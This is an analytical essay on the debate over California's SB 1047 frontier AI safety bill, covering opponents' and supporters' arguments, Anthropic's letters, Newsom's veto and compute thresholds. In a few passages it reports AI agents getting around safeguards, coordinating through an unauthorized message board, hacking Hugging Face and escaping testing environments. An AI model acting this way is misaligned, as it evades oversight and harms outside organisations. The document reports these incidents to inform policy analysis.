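### Vague duties would slow companies down or drive them out

Y Combinator's letter that summer made the inflammatory claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was wrong because, although the bill at that point required sworn certificates, Wiener pointed out that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not be perjury.

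Andreessen Horowitz argued that the officer who signed would have to judge how large various unlikely disasters might be, and that lawyers would advise listing every one of them, as they already do in financial disclosures. The state would then receive long documents with little information in them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in his comment on the *Open Letter* that if nobody knows what "reasonable care" means, the safest course for a company is to copy its competitors, which makes new approaches to safety legally dangerous. The final bill only partly supports this objection, because it told courts to consider the rigor of a company's own investigation as well as how the company compared with its competitors.

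Andreessen Horowitz also denied that the bill spared startups, but its evidence was weak. It argued that early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, and cited as proof how much several had raised from investors. It also warned that at least three models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill applied that threshold only to fine-tuning, whereas the three models on the firm's list (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4) had reached it in their original training.

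The eight House members told Newsom that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California", the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). One founder, Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, wrote under the veto letter that his company had already begun moving its offices out of the state. As evidence, Lofgren said that Meta had recently kept an advanced model out of the European Union because of EU rules, and Andreessen Horowitz said that Apple was holding back AI features there.

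Wiener replied that a company could not escape the bill by moving, and that the exodus predicted after the state's 2018 privacy law had never happened. The European cases do not really contradict him, because the companies withheld products from a market and did not move their headquarters. But those cases make the warning about withheld products more credible than supporters allowed. The bill's requirements before release could have led a company to sell its newest model in California a few months late.

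### The science of testing was not ready

In Meta's letter, deputy chief privacy officer Rob Sherman criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Lofgren argued that no standardized test could yet show with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm, so the bill based legal liability on guidance that was still hypothetical. Andreessen Horowitz made the same argument about audits, saying that neither the auditor nor the company would have an agreed measure of safety. The trade associations wanted NIST to finish its work first.

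Supporters had two replies. Wiener wrote in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that legislators who waited for complete clarity would never pass anything, and that NIST had already published a detailed draft. He and Gandhi also pointed to the labs' voluntary promises to test. Meta had made one, so it is hard to accept that the testing was impossible. But a company can keep a voluntary promise with whatever tests it has and face no penalty if they turn out to be poor, whereas under SB 1047 a poor test could have contributed to a fine or an injunction. Immature science is a good reason to be careful about penalties, but a weaker reason not to require companies to test and record the results.

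Some opponents also doubted the danger itself. The eight groups called mass-casualty harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research that language models cannot learn new skills independently. That finding does little to rule out most of the harms in the bill, which involved a person using a model and did not require the model to learn anything on its own. Lofgren said more moderately that there was little scientific evidence of such harm but plenty of evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Wiener answered that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons risks in their models, and that other bills before the legislature dealt with the harms Lofgren named.

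### Where the opponents disagreed, and what August changed

OpenAI treated weapons risks as serious enough for the National Security Council, while NetChoice and its co-signers treated them as speculation, so a legislator could not have satisfied both. Khanna and Lofgren wanted more regulation of deepfakes and misinformation, but Wiener told Lofgren that some of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting bills on those issues. Lofgren and Eshoo, like several startup founders, feared that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies, most of which were lobbying against it.

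The two representatives also supported the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute. In May, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed a letter that listed CalCompute among the bill's costs to the state, but in August it signed another that expressed regret that legislators had cut the project down to a feasibility study.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face were the most constructive critics. They praised CalCompute, asked for specific changes and offered to help draft them, though they also thought the bill's basic structure needed work. The August amendments addressed some of these requests and several complaints from firmer opponents.

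| Objection | Who raised it | The August change | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers risked perjury charges | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz | Dropped the penalty of perjury | Ordinary law on false filings |
| No minimum cost for fine-tuning | Andreessen Horowitz | Added a $10 million minimum | Duties of the original developer |
| Shutdown duty could reach published models | Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren | Limited it to models the developer controls | Shutdown of the developer's own copies |
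| "Reasonable assurance" was too open-ended | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Replaced it with "reasonable care" | Disputes over what is reasonable |
| A new state regulator | SIIA and other associations | Dropped the Frontier Model Division | An existing agency and a larger board |
| Courts could order a model's deletion | SIIA and other associations | Removed the explicit mention | Courts' general power to issue orders |

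The California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged only the changes on perjury and the timing of training, and wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo credited Wiener with "great improvements" and praised the new public reporting, but still asked the Speaker not to let the bill pass. They still objected that testing was immature, that open-weight models would suffer and that Congress should act instead. Further drafting might have eased the first two objections, but the third, which OpenAI also raised, applied to any state law of this kind. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported.

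## The supporters and their case

### Who backed the bill

Scott Wiener published an early outline of the bill, SB 294, a year before the veto. As his office explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the outline would have required labs to practise "responsible scaling" by testing their most advanced models and telling the state how they would respond to any danger they found. Anthropic's own safety policy has nearly the same name. Wiener told Lawfare that he had released the outline only to collect feedback.

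The three sponsoring groups had somewhat different aims. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was worried about catastrophe and national security. Economic Security California Action was more concerned with corporate power, and its director, Teri Olle, complained of the large technology companies' "outsized influence and unchecked power" in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, Olle's group came up with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, and someone apparently made a deal to combine the two groups' proposals. That would explain why a bill about mass casualties included the cluster. Encode Justice argued that young people would have to live with whatever harm AI caused.

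The best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun, who opposed the bill. On 7 August, Hinton and Bengio sent Newsom and the legislative leaders a letter co-signed by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons. A week later, Bengio responded to Fei-Fei Li's criticism with an op-ed that Wiener's office had helped place.

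Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building its own large models, posted on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Two former Pentagon officials had praised the bill when Wiener introduced it. One, Andrew Weber, who had overseen nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, was most worried that an adversary would steal a powerful model, according to *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

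Unions, women's groups and entertainers also supported the bill. The California council of the Service Employees International Union had registered its support by June. In September the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the women's group Fund Her each wrote to Newsom, as The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported. More than 120 actors and producers, including J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, signed another letter (*Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*). They thanked Newsom for signing bills that protected performers' digital likenesses and told him that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone", according to Government Technology. These groups could add little to the technical argument, but they made it harder to describe the bill as the project of a few researchers with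 unusual fears. The performers also had little to gain from SB 1047, since Newsom had already signed the bills that protected their own work.

### Catastrophe was plausible enough to prepare for

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) warned that people might misuse AI to build weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies were developing agents that could take significant actions without human direction. The professors admitted that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain, but thought that some could appear "within years, rather than decades".

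Wiener's evidence, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, was mostly about biology. He cited an expert who had tested one model intensively and found that such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" in a year, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected AI to be able to create new pathogens soon. Wiener insisted that the bill addressed tangible threats like these, not human extinction. But one of his allies, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, praised the bill as a framework for oversight against a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", which made it easier for opponents to describe the risks as science fiction.

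All of this was expert judgment about where a trend was going. Nobody could cite a catastrophe, and the same committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. The evidence on autonomous behavior has since become stronger. In 2026, as Wiener's office recounted in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, OpenAI agents got around their safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had criticized the bill two years earlier. The incident was not a critical harm, but the bill would have required the developer to report it if it had involved a covered model and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

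The four professors also argued, to people who doubted the danger, that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This works for liability, since a company that never causes a catastrophe never pays for one, but not for the rest of the bill, because companies would have had to pay for plans, tests and auditors whether or not the danger was real.

### Companies could drop their promises

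Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that voluntary commitments "may shift and change" when a company gets new leaders or faces new competitors (Wiener). The professors compared AI with aviation, where regulators had let Boeing police itself with "horrific" results. They also cited employees at some AI companies who had described "reckless" development, and strongly endorsed the whistleblower protections.

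Bengio also argued in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that a legal duty would keep companies that take precautions from losing ground to those that skip them. He wrote that society does not let drug or aircraft makers "grade their own homework". Yet he and the other professors also presented the bill's reliance on companies' own risk assessments as proof of how light it was. These positions are consistent only because the bill added outside checks, chiefly the annual audit, public safety plans and the attorney general's power to sue, though companies would still have decided most of what they were checked on.

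Some supporters took companies' opposition to the bill as evidence that their public support for regulation was insincere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had testified to the US Senate beside Sam Altman, recalled that Altman strongly favored regulation at the hearing while OpenAI worked privately to weaken the European Union's AI Act (Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*). *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024) makes a similar complaint. But a company can sincerely want regulation and still dislike a particular bill, so this inference depends on the claim that SB 1047 asked for little beyond what companies had already promised.

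### The bill wrote down what the labs had already promised

Wiener wrote in nearly every letter that the bill put into law what the labs had already promised. This was probably his most useful political argument, because it left companies opposing their own policies.

Opponents replied that a promise changes when the state attaches penalties to it, and the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition called these penalties "harsh". They also argued that Wiener described the bill as milder than its text. Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz's lawyer accused him of making legal claims "inconsistent with a plain reading" of the bill. The accusation was fair on at least one point. Wiener wrote on 1 July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but the 3 July version of the bill allowed fines for violations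 that had harmed nobody.

Several of the bill's duties also went beyond the labs' safety frameworks, which mainly committed them to assess each new generation of models and strengthen protections when the models became more dangerous. The bill added yearly audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and identity checks on cloud customers. The supporters' claim was therefore accurate about the bill's core requirements, a safety plan and testing, but overstated about the rest. Even with the core requirements, the law would have prevented a company from quietly weakening its plan.

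### Negligence law already applied, and only rich developers were covered

Negligence law already applied to developers, and Wiener called the bill's own liability "profoundly smaller" than what they faced under existing law. He thought SB 1047 would mainly clarify developers' legal obligations.

Supporters had to explain why a developer should be responsible at all for what a criminal does with its model. Anthropic gave the best explanation on their side in its July letter, discussed below. It argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer is not to blame, because it could not realistically have prevented this. An AI developer, however, can train its model to refuse, so it has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. This is a good reply to the Chamber of Commerce's comparison with engines and Mozilla's with word processors,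 since neither product can refuse a harmful use. It is weaker for open-weight models, since people can remove the training that makes a model refuse.

Bengio accepted that consequence. He said he had always supported open source but did not think it was good in all circumstances. His example was a published model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse images on a massive scale. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could take the model back. He wanted a democratic process, not "whichever AI company is most reckless", to decide how much risk was acceptable.

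On cost, supporters pointed to the $100 million minimum. Evan Conrad, founder of the San Francisco Compute Company, and Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*, endorsed the bill in February partly because it left smaller companies alone. Wiener said that startups were not covered, but the professors wrote that models above the minimum were out of reach "for all but the largest startups", a group that included Anthropic. They added that the bill was less restrictive than the rules in Europe and China. The European Union set its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

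Supporters also had to explain why a state should act and why the bill should focus on these harms. The professors pointed out that Congress was gridlocked and that the Supreme Court had just ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. That ruling would have made it harder for federal agencies to stretch old statutes to cover AI. When critics called for a law on deepfakes or bias instead, Lessig replied that nobody rejects a wildfire bill because it ignores floods, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024).

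### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic was the only leading lab to negotiate over the bill in public. On 23 July its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote that the company "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" but would support it if legislators made all the changes it listed (Anthropic (2024)). If they made only some of them, the company "may or may not" support the result.

The company wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", under which developers would have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. It objected to the state judging the plan's quality before anything had gone wrong. The company's leaders had spent months writing its own plan, and the first product launch under that plan still revealed many ambiguities. Dempsey argued that if even the company that wrote the first such policy was still learning, a new agency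 with no experience building frontier models could easily require the wrong things and lock the industry into them.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. The state would check that a company had published a plan, followed it and told the truth about it, and could also intervene if a catastrophe was imminent. If a defect in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. People who thought the risk was imaginary could choose not to prepare for it, but they would risk liability if they were wrong.

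Legislators adopted part of this on 15 August.

| Anthropic's request in July | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Limited fines to harm or imminent threats, but kept court orders for any violation |
| Let courts weigh the quality of the plan when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but gave its main jobs to another agency |
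| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Stop requiring a full list of tests before training | Adopted |
| Make fine-tuners responsible above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Adopted the $10 million minimum, alongside a compute threshold |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Kept 72 hours |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept them |
| Limit whistleblower rules to direct employees and to false statements or breaches of the plan | Kept contractors and the broader grounds |
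| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept it |

On 21 August, the day OpenAI came out against the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. He thought the new text was about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for, and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was "not certain of this" (Anthropic (2024)).

Amodei saw three benefits. First, every large developer would have to adopt a safety plan and be truthful about it. Some still had no plan, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. Second, linking liability to the quality of the plan would encourage companies to write plans that worked. Third, companies would have a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more capable models. He expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps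 one to three years, and said companies like his could bear the cost of complying.

He worried most about the audits. The agency's rules for auditors were binding, so the state might dictate the content of safety plans through the auditors after giving up the power to do so directly. He also thought that letting the attorney general seek court orders before any harm occurred could lead to overreach. He wrote that the remaining burdens were manageable if officials were judicious.

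That condition explains much of Amodei's hedging, because the law's effect would depend on rules nobody had written and officials nobody had appointed. He also feared that a clumsy law would lead people to associate preventing catastrophe with "burdensome or illogical rules", which he considered one of the worst outcomes for the field. He blamed the bill's proponents for recognizing this too late. He expected detailed rules to make sense later, perhaps in two or three years, once the industry had established best practices.

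Anthropic had a commercial interest in the bill. Its amendments would have reduced its exposure to lawsuits before a disaster occurred, and a company that already has a safety plan loses less than its rivals when the law requires one. Even so, its statement that compliance was feasible carries more weight than it would from an advocacy group, because Anthropic would have had to comply. Amodei agreed with OpenAI that the federal government was in theory the better regulator, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

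Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, never asked Newsom to sign the bill. The sponsors' statement after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), summarized his letter as a belief that the bill was "good on balance", leaving out the letter's "likely" and its doubts. A year later, when Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53, it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047.

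### Supporters who thought the bill too weak

The amendments that won Anthropic's qualified approval disappointed some supporters. Marcus still wanted Newsom to sign, but thought the new version could "basically" be used only after something very bad had happened. He was nearly right about fines but wrong about court orders. His underlying objection also applies to Anthropic's theory of deterrence. The threat of damages deters a company less when the harm could exceed everything it owns, or when its leaders do not believe the disaster will happen.

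The professors had called even the stricter July text "the bare minimum". Hinton had praised the original bill in February as legislation with "real teeth", and Wiener's office reprinted the quote in August, after legislators had weakened the bill. Hinton still supported it in September, when he signed the statement of support from employees of leading AI companies, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Academics including Lessig had conceded the week before that the bill did not address every risk, but backed it as a "solid step forward".

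## The governor's reasons for the veto

In his three-page *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computation rather than their actual risk, and that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also wrote that it ignored where people deployed a system and lacked an empirical basis. He did not mention open-weight models, liability, audits or the shutdown duty, which had taken up much of the opponents' letters.

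Newsom also rejected several of the opponents' arguments. OpenAI had wanted to leave frontier models to the federal government, but he thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He disagreed with claims that there was no problem to solve and that states had no role in matters of national security. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

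These concessions left Newsom little room to disagree with SB 1047 in principle, because an enforceable safety protocol was the core of the bill. Mowshowitz made this point in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply to the veto message. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed the criticism while the bill could still be amended. Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom's stated reasons were his real ones, but the stated reasons may be right or wrong whatever his motives were.

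### Size and cost as a measure of danger

Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right that size is a poor measure of danger. Supporters of compute thresholds mostly agree, and defend them as a way of deciding whom to regulate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the usual argument that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a rule tied to compute would not affect anyone else. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model crossed the threshold would have had to find out whether it was dangerous.

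According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. In September 2024, no public model had reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill looked set to exempt the whole industry for a few months and then cover the next generation of models.

The strongest evidence for Newsom's objection came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with internal data on how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He attributed this to algorithmic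 progress, meaning better methods that get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

SB 1047 required a newly trained model to meet both a compute threshold and a $100 million minimum, so a model below 10^26 operations would have been exempt whatever it cost to train. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would therefore have needed no safety plan, pre-release assessment or outside audit under the bill, although Anthropic was clearly one of the companies Wiener had in mind. If the company also trained a larger model, the duties would have applied only to that model and its derivatives, because the bill covered individual models and not everything a company made.

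The way a court counted the operations might also have mattered. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and actions. The bill referred to the computing used to train a model but did not say whether reinforcement learning counted, though it can add a lot of ability. Radar Digital reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

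### Could the state have fixed the threshold?

Supporters could reply that the bill anticipated this problem, since it required the Government Operations Agency to update the compute threshold every year to fit models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. But the first update, due by 2027, would have come too late for the models of 2026. The bill would also have covered only training runs that exceeded both the threshold and the amount of computing that $100 million could buy, and the agency could not change the $100 million minimum. Once that sum bought more computing than the threshold, lowering the threshold would have achieved nothing. The table leaves out the adjustment for inflation.

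| Price of 10^18 operations | Computing that $100 million buys | Runs covered with a threshold of 10^26 | Runs covered if the agency halves the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 5 × 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 5 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 | 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| $0.50 | 2 × 10^26 | Above 2 × 10^26 | Above 2 × 10^26 |

Lowering the compute threshold would have covered more models only while 10^18 operations cost more than a dollar. If Mowshowitz was right that the price would fall below that by 2027, the agency could not then have covered the efficient models Kaplan described, and the legislature would have had to lower the $100 million cost minimum.

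The benchmark test that Wiener dropped from the bill in June was the part that best answered the governor's complaint, and it might well have covered the top Claude models of 2026. The cost requirement that replaced it gave small companies a clear exemption.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It also reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also a measure of size. He may have changed his mind after hearing from the experts he convened, and a law that relies mostly on disclosure does less damage if it covers the wrong companies. Still, it is hard to argue that a size threshold was a sufficient reason to reject SB 1047, because SB 53 could give the public false comfort as easily as SB 1047 could.

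Any replacement for the compute threshold would have its own problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan answered that this ignores reinforcement learning, and that limiting only pretraining could push developers to do more reinforcement learning. Anthropic preferred to combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much of the work of building new AI it does. These measures are closer to what Newsom meant by actual risk, but most of them require a model that already exists. SB 1047 used compute because its duties began before training.

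### Smaller and specialized models

Newsom predicted that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so. The evidence is stronger for small models than for specialized ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation, and that the small model keeps much of the large one's performance. SB 1047 would probably not have covered distilled models, because its definition of a derivative included copies of a covered model, with or without changes, and a distilled model is a new model with its own weights.

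*Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four other ways to get frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or have it use much more computing per answer. None of the legal thresholds the paper compares counts computing done while a model runs (inference).

All of this concerns general-purpose models that needed less training compute than lawmakers expected. Newsom gave no example of a specialized model as dangerous as a frontier one, and Kaplan's disclosure doesn't provide one, because the Claude models are general-purpose. A specialized model for designing proteins, for example, might be a serious danger in the wrong hands, but judging that would require evidence about that model.

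Even if Newsom was right on both counts, a gap in a bill's coverage is normally a reason to widen the coverage. The veto left both large and small models without binding rules. Mowshowitz also noted that Newsom had warned a few weeks earlier about the bill's "chilling effect", which fits poorly with a complaint that it exempted too many developers. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought it sensible to single out the most expensive models, partly because this makes it easier for startups to enter the market.

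Wider coverage could also burden smaller developers and favor better-funded labs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised this objection to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations when the debate returned in late 2026, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He put the leading frontier models at about 10^27 operations, far above Kaplan's figure for most Claude models. Companies may differ that much in the computation they use. If so, no single threshold can cover efficient frontier developers without also covering everyone else who trains at the same scale, and a capability or revenue test would have to help determine who is covered.

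### Where people use a system

Newsom objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He was right that the bill did not consider these factors. Reporters explaining the veto contrasted small models that handle medical records or help run electrical grids with large ones that answer customer-service questions. SB 1047 would have regulated only the developers of the large ones.

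Newsom's objection about basic functions is misleading. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers would have had no duties under the bill, which placed duties only on developers and operators of large computing clusters. Once the developer had met the conditions for release, its customers could have used the model for basic functions without any further step. The objection holds in a weaker form, because if the developer had delayed a model over a biological risk, customer-service users would have had to wait too.

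A deployment-based rule attaches duties to particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or the control of a power station. This suits harms that depend on context. For example, a biased hiring tool does its damage when an employer uses it, and the state can usually find the employer. Several bills Newsom had just signed addressed known risks of this kind.

A rule about deployment does much less about theft. If thieves copy the weights of a model that its developer has trained but not released, there is no deployment to regulate, and the thieves then choose where the model runs. The developer is the one who can act, and the useful time to do so is before the theft. The California Legislature's final text therefore required cybersecurity protections before training began, including protections against well-funded attackers. Lawmakers could extend a deployment rule to cover how a model is stored,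 but the level of protection would then have to depend on what the model could do in anyone's hands. Newsom's criteria were meant to avoid that kind of judgment about the model.

Mowshowitz applied the same reasoning to models whose weights a company publishes. Anyone who downloads a general-purpose model can use it for anything it is capable of, whatever uses the company permits, because nobody can enforce restrictions on downloaded copies. "Danger and ability to cause catastrophic events are absolutely model properties," he wrote. This is slightly overstated, since the danger also depends on who has the model and what defenses others have, but a law can do little about either once the weights are public.

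Newsom's criteria less clearly cover dangerous internal use. An AI company might give an unreleased model access to its servers and use it to write code or run experiments. This is not obviously a high-risk environment, a critical decision or a use of sensitive data. Lawmakers could define deployment broadly enough to include it. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo's finding that the European Union's AI Act applies to systems that companies deploy internally, with narrow exceptions, although the resulting duties remain undeveloped. SB 1047 covered such use more directly, because developers had to meet its conditions before using a model for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law.

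Those exceptions matter because models can cause harm during testing. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. SB 1047 would not have required a company to complete its assessment until before the model was used. But if the model was large enough, the company would already have needed a safety plan, security protections and the ability to shut the model down, and it would have had to report incidents. A law that applied only from deployment would have required none of this during a test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the best-known incident, a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, fell below SB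 53's reporting threshold.

By November 2026, Newsom's position had changed greatly since his veto message. That month, after a September executive order, he released recommendations that called for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

Regulating uses of AI can also be more burdensome than regulating models. The policy writer Dean Ball warned that it would lead to endless paperwork, and pointed out that an earlier Newsom order already required prospective state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Such rules would apply even to businesses that had never trained a model, which SB 1047 would not have covered.

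### The demand for evidence

Newsom's veto message did not define the "empirical trajectory analysis" he wanted. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported an accompanying statement in which he described it as a science-based study of frontier models, "their capabilities and attendant risks", and said that Fei-Fei Li and other researchers would help the state produce it. He presumably meant using test results and past trends to judge what models would soon be able to do, and basing the rules on that.

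SB 1047 was open to this criticism in one respect, because its text contained no analysis to justify the threshold of 10^26 operations, a figure that had already appeared in Biden's executive order. Wiener replied that it was "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said that leading AI experts had helped write it. Their involvement is evidence of expertise, but it does not explain why the threshold should be 10^26 instead of half or twice as much.

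However, the bill provided for much of what Newsom asked for. The yearly updates to the threshold had to reflect technological developments and scientific literature. Newsom praised the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body within NIST, for its evidence-based guidance on national security risks. SB 1047 required developers to consider the institute's guidance and required the state's own audit rules and safety guidance to be consistent with it.

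The agency's instructions were to consider how much computing had gone into covered models that seemed likely to cause critical harm, but they did not mention dangerous models below the threshold. Evidence about those models could have come from the scientific literature or public comments, but the agency would have had to look for it.

The harder problem is that AI companies hold most of the relevant evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench bad rules and acting too late may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way out, because the law makes companies disclose evidence that can inform stricter rules later. This is a good argument for starting with a disclosure law, and probably the best defense of the governor's demand for evidence. It does less to justify having no law in the meantime, since SB 1047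 would also have produced public safety plans, audit reports and incident reports. Anthropic voluntarily published the most telling evidence against the bill's threshold more than two years after the veto.

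## How far safety protocols, testing, audits and shutdown capability would have slowed development

Newsom wanted evidence about which models were dangerous, but neither side had much evidence about whether SB 1047 would slow AI development. Wiener told reporters in August 2024 that the bill was "not going to in any way impede innovation" (Fortune, 2024). The opponents' economic study predicted that much of California's AI industry would close or leave. Neither Wiener nor the study estimated how many days the bill would have added to the release of a model.

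A company could have done most of the work SB 1047 required while a model was training or after its release, so only a few duties would have delayed the release of a finished model. For a developer that already tested its models seriously, those duties would probably have added roughly a day to a few weeks to each major release. For a company that did little testing of its own, or one that found a real danger, the delay could have been two months or more.

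### What compliance would have cost

The opponents' study, Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), appeared on a California Chamber of Commerce site three days before the August amendments. Its figures describe what California had to lose, such as the $27.4 billion that Bay Area AI startups raised in 2023, but not how much of it the bill would have put at risk. Some figures are also imprecise. For example, the study counts 111,259 jobs in an official category for research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, which must include many people who do not work on AI.

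Encina attributed the exodus to legal uncertainty. It repeated Andreessen Horowitz's questions about whether the $100 million minimum included salaries, data or earlier training runs. The bill's June text had already excluded salaries and data by counting only computing, at average cloud prices, but it did not settle whether earlier runs counted.

The best sources on how much work SB 1047 would have created for a company concern similar rules. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter, and estimated the hours this would take. Several trade groups called the estimate far too low. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. Their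 answers for the federal rule differed by a factor of four.

Rinehart then applied a similar method to New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). This is the closest available comparison with SB 1047, because the act then required a safety protocol and outside audits and banned the deployment of unreasonably risky models. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that changed the act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

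State officials have estimated only the government's costs. *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025) gives the California Department of Justice's cost forecast for Wiener's later bill. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure much stricter than SB 1047, under which a commission could delay increases in a model's capabilities.

| Source of the estimate | Rule | Method | Result | Interest |
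|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encina Advisors | SB 1047, July 2024 text | Totals for jobs, investment and taxes | Much of the industry closes or leaves; no cost or delay given | Published by an opponent |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Federal reporting rule | Agency estimate | 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 each for 15 companies | Proposed the rule |
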